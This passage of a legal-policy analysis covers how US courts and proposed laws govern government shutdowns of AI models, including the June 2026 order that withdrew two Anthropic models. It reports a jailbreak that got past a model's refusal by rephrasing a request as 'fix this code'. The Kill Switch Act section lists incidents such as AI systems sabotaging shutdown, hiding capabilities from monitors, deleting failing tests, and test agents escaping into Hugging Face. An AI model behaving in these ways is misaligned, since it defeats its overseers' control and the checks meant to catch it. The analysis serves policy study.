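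Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the label under the 2018 procurement law. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war. The court upheld the label on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The majority also found that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

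Different wording explains part of the conflict between the courts. The statute at issue in the California case covers an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system, and lacks the word "manipulate", on which the Washington majority relied. But Anthropic raised constitutional claims in both courts, and judges considering much the same events reached opposite results. The ban on retaliation is fixed, but it protects a company only if a judge finds that officials meant to retaliate. Lin relied heavily on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written. If they had written only about software security, Anthropic would have had much less evidence of that motive.

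For now, the Washington ruling lets the Defense Department keep Claude out of defence work, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider bans on federal agencies and on contractors' other business. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the Washington decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

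### Notice and a hearing

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for haste. This weighing has nonetheless produced a fairly firm rule that the government must offer a hearing before it acts, unless the matter is urgent.

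The case shows how much a hearing can matter. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. An exchange of letters beforehand could have corrected the mistake.

Nine days before Lin's ruling, the Washington appeals court ruled in favour of Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that officials must notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before labelling it this way, unless there is a specific need for urgency. These protections would help a developer less if the evidence against its model came from classified hacking tests.

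In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt decision on temporary relief and then a full hearing. That precedent would support a two-day halt on a model with a hearing straight afterwards. It gives little support to the June export-control order against Anthropic, which officials issued without notice or published criteria, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

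A company that already holds a licence can usually demand a hearing before officials revoke it. A first-time applicant has a weaker claim to a hearing unless the statute guarantees a licence to everyone who passes the tests. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to define that entitlement and state when it begins.

### Compensation for a lost model

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but closing a harmful business usually doesn't count as a taking. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles banned brickmaking in a residential district, which cut the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000. The Supreme Court upheld the ban as a lawful use of the city's power to protect the public, and the owner received no compensation.

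In takings claims, courts now usually weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A ten-day suspension would cost a developer about 2.7% of a model's yearly revenue, far too little for a claim to succeed. A permanent shutdown could destroy the whole value of a model that cost $1 billion to train. Even then the claim might fail, because the Supreme Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of property other than land should expect that new rules may make it worthless.

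A developer would have a much stronger claim if officials took its weights for the government's own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring growers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), an agency may also owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The same could apply to an agency that leaks model weights it obtained in an inspection.

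A developer that wins a takings claim normally gets compensation rather than its model back. The Takings Clause gives the government a reason to avoid mistaken shutdowns, but it doesn't stop a government that is willing to pay.

### Warrants and inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An inspector who wants to enter a data centre without the owner's consent normally needs a warrant, but getting one is easy. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the inspector does not have to suspect a violation if they can show that the company was chosen under a neutral inspection plan. A law that had officials evaluate every model above a compute threshold would meet that standard.

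Inspectors need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries, where owners know to expect inspections. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it refused to add hotels, although cities had licensed and inspected them for generations. Frontier AI has almost no history of inspection, so it probably wouldn't qualify either. The government could argue that dangerous models resemble guns more than hotels, but it would do better to draft a law that does not depend on this argument.

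Under *Patel*, Los Angeles could demand to see a hotel's guest register, but it could not punish a refusal until the owner had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law on frontier models could follow the same approach by giving a developer 48 hours to challenge a demand for its weights, with an exception for emergencies.

The Fourth Amendment may still apply when private auditors carry out inspections. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. If a statute compels an audit and gives regulators the results, a developer could argue that the auditor is acting for the state.

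### The right to compute

Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". Any government action that restricts this must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That wording closely follows strict scrutiny, so a state licence for training runs would face a far harder test than ordinary business regulation does.

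The law names some compelling interests in advance, including stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. It also places a mild duty on anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure. They must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, but may do so after the system is in use.

Montana's law limits only state and local governments, so it could not stop a federal shutdown. A later legislature could also repeal it by an ordinary vote. In 2025 New Hampshire lawmakers proposed a more durable version as an amendment to the state constitution, and legislators in Ohio introduced a right-to-compute bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, has drafted a version for other states. Such a law would matter much more in California, which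 is home to several leading developers and already regulates them.

### European rights to property and business

Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, which the US Constitution does not mention and American courts give little protection of its own. The right is weak in practice, so it gives European developers less of an advantage than its text suggests. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster let its rivals show short extracts from football matches for almost nothing, because public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways.

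The freedom to conduct a business sometimes helps a company win in court. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice rejected the order, partly because of the burden on the provider's business. A developer could cite the case against an order to monitor every user's requests indefinitely.

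Article 17 requires fair compensation when the state deprives an owner of property, but lets the state regulate how property is used where necessary for the general interest. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice held that authorities could order fish farms to destroy diseased stock without compensating them. The state could probably also order the withdrawal of a dangerous model without compensation, much as it could under the American takings cases.

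Inspections need less advance approval in Europe. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the European Commission could search a company's offices without a judge's permission if courts could fully review the search afterwards. This supports the Commission's power to demand a model's weights without asking a judge first, although a later judgment cannot restore the secrecy of weights that leak during an evaluation.

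EU courts can also annul a decision for misuse of powers, the nearest equivalent to the American rule on retaliation. The company must produce objective evidence that officials acted exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. An American developer needs to show only that its criticism was a substantial motive for the decision, and the government must then prove that it would have acted anyway. If officials had mixed motives, a US court could therefore strike down an order that an EU court would uphold.

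## What did the shutdown of two models in June 2026 show?

No court has ruled on the June 2026 export order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users, one of them for 19 days. The government and the company still disagree about how dangerous the models were. Their disagreement matters much more for weighing the order's benefits against its harms than for judging whether officials followed a fair procedure.

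### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public, and its filters blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards through prompting), and the government learned of their report.

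At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons. The restrictions applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed online.

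Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put at more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed blocked until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it returned to users worldwide the next day.

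Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. These promises go well beyond fixing one flaw, although Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of existing work. Mythos remained limited to the US institutions while the company discussed wider access with officials. The licence requirement had ended, so Anthropic apparently kept this limit to cooperate with the government and was no longer under an order to do so.

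### Can a model be exported without leaving the country?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

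Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that concern. But the second ground does not justify cutting off a hospital in Canada.

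It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad uses its model, since the weights never leave its servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting people use software remotely is not an export if the company does not hand over the underlying technology or source code.

The department's best reply is probably that foreign companies can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, which engineers can sometimes do. Yet the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the possibility of laborious copying does not seem to be enough to make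 access to a model an export.

Rozenshtein suggested another theory, under which the model's answers are the controlled technology. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberweapon. This theory avoids the problem that the weights never move, but it does not fit the June letter well, because Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. It would also justify blocking only the dangerous answers, unless the company's filters were too weak to separate them from the rest.

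Officials may have chosen export law because they had no better option. Christakis reviews the alternatives in *The Anthropic episode*. The president's emergency economic powers require him to declare an emergency that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt "informational materials". The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, so it is poorly suited to stopping it. Export law was available immediately, but it restricts people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they are. As written, the order barred an allied country's security team from using Fable but let an American criminal keep using it.

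Christakis concluded that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, because officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily. European politicians who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe were therefore probably wrong about its purpose. But if Christakis is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to get a result that no statute let it order directly.

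### Why the courts could do little

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is unreasonable or lacks evidence. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from this review and from the Act's rules on public notice and comment. A company can still claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. The federal appeals court in Washington has called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the company must show that officials plainly violated a specific and mandatory command in the statute.

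Katsas (2022) applied this standard for that court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*. The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist for using forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that the statute allowed blacklisting for threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation but did not list human rights. It lost because another clause let the department take any other necessary action that the law did not prohibit. The court also deferred to the government on national security, which made the test even harder to meet.

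A developer who argued that remote use is not an export would face the same difficulty, because showing an ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough to win. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law, and critics of the June order often cite the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The textile company had made a similar argument from a pending bill, and Katsas replied that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command.

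A claim that officials skipped a required step might do better. On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). If the four members read the statute correctly, the department violated a specific requirement of the kind that courts will still enforce.

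Kessler's answer also showed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Cutting off all of a model's foreign users can therefore require the agreement of fewer departments than restoring access for a single user.

No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic might have claimed unconstitutional retaliation, as it did over the supply-chain label. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, but Lutnick signed it. Lutnick's formal letter is much weaker evidence of a retaliatory motive than the insults that helped Anthropic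 win in California.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on social media the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and the company had broken through the safeguards that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that this jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. The government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once the company fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware.

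Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The think tank CEPA reports that Anthropic also says it had 90 minutes to comply and got no technical details.

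Both sides may be describing the same conversation. An official who believed Fable was a weapon could see a request to withdraw it within 90 minutes as a fair chance to cooperate, and anything but agreement as refusal. A company that thought the flaw was trivial and had not seen the evidence could see the same request as an ultimatum.

More evidence has emerged about how serious the jailbreak was, and most of it favours Anthropic:

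- Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could reproduce the one exploit, or working attack, in Amazon's report.
- Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, said it showed ordinary defensive work. The researchers had planted flaws in some code, and Fable refused to review it for security problems. It cooperated when they asked it to "fix this code".
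- Some of the officials involved later considered the document that had alarmed them misleading, according to a *New York Times* report that Christakis summarised.
- The Commerce Department's own testing centre examined Fable's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic.

Three of these four points come from Anthropic or from someone it chose to consult. The company also left the exploit out of its first statement and disclosed it only on 30 June. But the government has published no findings that contradict the company's tests, and Sacks's account of the danger rests on his word.

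The officials may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor reported that the government feared Mythos had reached a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, listed a third explanation in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, that the order continued the administration's feud with the company. He doubted that the public would ever learn which of the three was decisive.

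Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, but the reasons behind it are not public. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks. The government has not released that evaluation, the standard that Fable failed on 12 June, or the one it met on 30 June.

### Weighing the order

If Sacks is right, the order served an important purpose, and cutting off access would clearly help. Officials had also tried a milder step first by asking the company to act, and it had refused. Even so, the order restricted more than the danger required. The jailbreak got past Fable's filters, but the organisations using Mythos already had Anthropic's permission to use its hacking abilities, so a flaw in Fable was no reason to take Mythos away from them. If the real worry was the Korean company, officials could have cut off that company alone.

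The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was also hard to justify. Rozenshtein pointed out that it could have kept some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw from working with the model. The second letter dropped the ban for Mythos while Fable was still blocked, which suggests that it had never been necessary.

If Anthropic is right, the order barely served its purpose. An attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5, or from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, while defenders lost one of their best tools. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* would require officials to show, before restricting an American model, that foreign and open-weight models do not already offer the same ability.

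Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach and contrasts it with one in which a dangerous ability justifies controls even if other models share it. The weakness of the incremental approach is that every developer could point to rival models with the same ability, so officials could never restrict any of them. But that is an argument for restricting all the models that share a dangerous ability, not for restricting one company's models and leaving GPT-5.5 alone.

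A judge would need to know who was right about the jailbreak before Alexy's weight formula could be of any use. The withdrawal was a serious interference (4) if only the two models count, but perhaps a moderate one (2) if the other models that Anthropic could still sell count too. If Sacks is right and the evidence of serious harm (4) was reliable (1), the result is either 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a tie, or 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, in which case the order stands. If Anthropic is right and the order prevented only light harm (1), the result is 4 or 2, and the company's right prevails either way.

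### Were milder steps available?

Maldonado argued that the government should have followed software security practice by describing the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, setting a deadline for a fix, and taking stronger measures only if the fix failed. That approach suits a minor flaw well, but it is riskier if Sacks is right, because Anthropic needed up to 18 days to produce the new filter and attackers could have used Fable during that time.

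Blocking one ability might have worked under either account. The new filter sends suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Until the filter was ready, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request involving code to that model. Programmers would have lost a great deal, but everyone else could have kept using Fable. It is not publicly known whether either side proposed this.

Maldonado called the settlement proof that narrower options existed. That is true for Mythos, which Anthropic had originally released with tiered access. For Fable, the settlement proves only that a narrower option existed on 30 June, after Anthropic had built the filter. Supporters of the order could add that Anthropic cooperated so fully because it had lost both models.

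### Which fixed limits would have stopped the order?

| Fixed limit | Would it have stopped the order? | Cost if the danger was grave |
|---|---|---|
| **Written reasons in every order** | Yes, because the letter gave none | The time it takes to write them |
| **A published standard before any order** | Yes, because none existed | Officials could not act until they had published one |
| **A hearing first, without exceptions** | Yes | Fable stays online until the hearing |
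| **A judge's approval first** | Only if the judge refused | A delay of hours, or of a weekend |
| **Orders lapse after two days unless a judge extends them** | No, but it would have ended on 14 June without a judge's extension | None, if the judge sees the danger |
| **Equal treatment of models with the same abilities** | Yes if Anthropic is right, probably not if Sacks is | Little |

Only the last of these limits requires settling the dispute about the jailbreak first. The other three would have stopped the order as Lutnick issued it, whoever was right. This is an advantage when one side holds the evidence and will not publish it, but it also means a strict hearing requirement would have protected Fable even if the model was as dangerous as Sacks believed.

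The two-day limit avoids most of that harm. Lutnick could have acted on Friday evening as he did, but by Sunday evening he would have had to show a judge the Amazon report. Anthropic had claimed on Friday that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, so the judge could have asked the Commerce Department's testing centre to compare the two models. A deferential judge might still have extended the order on the government's word, but the government would have had to put its reasons on record.

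Publishing a standard need not take long either. Mayer Brown noted that the department's control list has a holding category for new technologies. Officials could use it to publish the technical features that concern them, so every developer would know whether its models qualified.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian asked for several of the same protections: a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had used an earlier version of Mythos to fix 271 bugs in one release of its Firefox browser. He therefore had a direct interest in keeping such models available, but he still believed the danger was real. Amodei had asked for a similar process two days before the letter came. Rozenshtein, who found the government's legal authority plausible, also wanted Congress to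 set standards and a defined procedure, and several bills have since tried to do so.

### The case for acting fast

The best defence of the order rests on what officials knew on 12 June. A company that had invested in Anthropic, and so had reason to want Fable to succeed, warned them that Fable's safeguards had failed. Anyone in the world could sign up to use the model. If the warning was right, attackers could have found serious flaws in hospital or banking software that weekend, and nobody could have taken that knowledge back. A mistaken order would lose Anthropic some revenue, but the company could switch the model back on. Hoefer made the general point that a government "can't un-export a capability" after it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Christakis, who criticised the order's secrecy and its use of nationality, thought European officials would have come under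 pressure to act on a similar warning.

Some of the critics' evidence is also weaker than it looks. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter against the order, and their leaders argued that other models had comparable abilities. As evidence, Krikorian cited a British government test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. But ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equal, and Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5.

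This defence justifies the halt on Friday night much better than the 18 days that followed. Officials who act on a warning they have not checked should check it quickly, and Anthropic's tests suggest that comparing Fable with other public models was not difficult. Urgency also does not justify leaving the evidence out of the letter, since Anthropic could not repair a flaw that nobody had properly described to it.

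### After the models came back

British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it went offline. Maldonado expects cautious customers to split their work among several suppliers, at extra cost. She also fears that developers will disclose fewer flaws if disclosure can lead to a recall. Froman predicted that other countries would have to choose between American models they might suddenly lose and weaker ones, largely from China. The forecasts date from the weeks around the shutdown. The incentives they describe are plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much customers or developers changed their behaviour.

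The R Street Institute warned that this administration or a later one could use the same kind of order against any developer it finds inconvenient. It also doubted that such an order can work as written, since foreign users can hide their location and Americans can forward the model's answers abroad. If a company can obey an order only by withdrawing the model from everyone, the order is in practice a shutdown order.

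Kessler's testimony in July supports the warning about future use. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could make the next developer submit its model for the review that the June executive order calls voluntary. Kessler replied that any company tempted to skip the review now knows the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict that company's models, according to S&P Global.

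## How do current proposals set triggers, steps and safeguards?

If Congress gave officials a power designed for dangerous models, they would no longer have to rely on an export law, as they did in June 2026. Lawmakers, two developers and the state of California have each proposed such rules. All of the proposals except OpenAI's would let a government halt a model already in use. They differ on whether something must go wrong first, whether a judge must agree, and when the order ends.

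Two of the proposals are House bills introduced on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce.

Neither bill had become law by early December. In September, the FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its co-sponsors, was pushing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Even committee approval might not have helped much, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee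 this Summer*).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework and October draft bill | OpenAI's June framework | California's November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed incident has occurred, with or without harm | An imminent catastrophic risk | Draft: an imminent threat of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A planned release | An emergency |
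| **Who decides** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Draft: a federal judge in Washington | The developer | State officials |
| **Steps** | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown | Restriction or suspension, in whole or in part | Draft: suspension. Framework: also fines and a block on new releases | Recommendations only | Immediate shutdown |
| **Duration** | No end date | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Framework: emergency measures could lapse unless a court upholds them | No order to time | For legislators to settle |
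| **Review** | The Secretary reconsiders, then an appeals court | A hearing in the department, then a court once the order is final | Draft: the judge decides first | No order to review | For legislators to settle |
| **Penalty for defiance** | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Framework: fines that grow with global revenue | Unspecified, for breaking testing or disclosure duties | For legislators to settle |

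### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would require large companies to build a way to stop their systems and would let the government order them to use it.

The first part would give the Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 90 days to write rules. The rules would require a company to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems above the bill's $100 million compute threshold. They probably wouldn't cover a company that only publishes weights for download, because the bill covers technology offered through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

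The "graduated deployment-corrections framework" also belongs to this first part. It lists suspension and shutdown alongside milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. The U.S. House of Representatives text only requires the Secretary to consider making companies able to take these steps, so the Secretary could reject the framework after considering it and still comply. Even a Secretary who adopted it would not have to try a milder step before a more severe one.

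Orders come under the second part. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, and must determine that "a covered incident has occurred". The order must then be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A prediction of harm is not enough. This looks like a strict condition until one reads the list of incidents, because only one of the four requires anyone to suffer harm:

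- someone, or the system itself, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and this happens often. Officials could therefore find a covered incident for almost any widely used system, so the word "proportionate" would be nearly the only limit on what they could do.

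The list is also too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, objects that this exempts the incidents that prompted the bill, since OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion still applies. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, so the sponsors presumably want to cover such cases and should make the wording clearer.

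The same announcement presents the bill as an answer to the June shutdown, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". This is also doubtful, because officials then feared that people would trick a model into helping them hack, and such misuse fits none of the four incidents well. Officials might have to use export law again, which the bill would still allow.

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown on 1 March. The company has until 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays offline while the request is pending. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request counts as refused if no answer comes. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, until 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and does not specify how closely the judges should examine the Secretary's evidence. The company could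 ask the court to suspend the order until it rules, but it would have to persuade judges who have recently deferred to the government on national security.

The bill sets no end date for an order, provides no compensation, and does not require an order to be lifted once the danger has passed. The lack of a duty to lift an order could matter more than the lack of an end date. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to build the filter that allowed Fable to return. A company that took 18 days under this bill would miss the 48-hour window for reconsideration by more than two weeks. It could still go to court, but the court would review the original order, which may have been justified when the Secretary issued it. The company would have no formal way to show that it had since fixed the problem.

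A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill does not guarantee a hearing before a shutdown. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is about 15% of daily revenue, so a company determined to keep its model running might pay the penalty. The Attorney General could then ask a court to enforce the order.

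### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs, but only after finding an imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of a few kinds of model behavior, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

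The word "imminent" may limit officials less than it seems to. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is years away, so on a literal reading almost any catastrophic risk would qualify. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

The act partly resolves the dispute over whether officials may restrict a model when competing models can do the same things. It excludes the risk from information that the public can already find in similar form, unless the other source is an AI model. A developer therefore could not escape an order just by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. The developer might still argue that help with a weapon is "publicly available" if any chatbot offers it, because the act uses that phrase elsewhere in the definition without the exception for AI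 models.

Orders come in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent to do this first, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

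If the provisional order arrives on 1 March, it lapses by 15 April at the latest. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day should have a decision by 31 March, and the order then lapses on 7 April unless a final order has replaced it. The Secretary cannot extend the period by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proof and must give the developer all the information behind the order. There is no exception for classified evidence, so officials who relied on secret hacking tests would have to share the results with the developer. The weakness is that the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

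No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, the developer may never get a review. A shutdown as long as Fable's, which lasted 19 days in June, could begin and end under this act without a judge examining the evidence. The act makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a company that accepts the law but claims that officials used it to punish criticism, as Anthropic successfully argued in California over its blacklisting. American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, but they might let Congress postpone one.

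Once an order is final, the developer's position is much stronger than it was under export law. The federal district court in Washington must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit being filed and can strike the order down if it is arbitrary or lacks a legal basis. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks up to ten years in prison, which probably deters better than the daily fine.

The act does not require orders to be proportionate, but it contains a rule close to the necessity condition in the proportionality test. The Secretary can restrict particular users, uses or channels of access, and must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent the imminent risk. This duty applies only after the order has taken effect. A developer can apply to have restrictions lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Suppose an order takes a model offline because it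 helps people attack power stations. If the developer then builds a filter that reliably blocks such requests, the Secretary has to let the rest of the service resume.

The act's strongest fixed limit is a clause that would bar every federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The clause covers actions that have the effect of "conditioning" a release, so a developer might be able to use it against informal pressure of the kind that delayed GPT-5.6. But it applies only if that risk is the officials' reason for acting. If they restricted a model because a foreign intelligence service might get hold of it, they could argue that this was a different reason and that export law still applied. The developer would then have to prove the real reason, which is difficult when the order doesn't give one.

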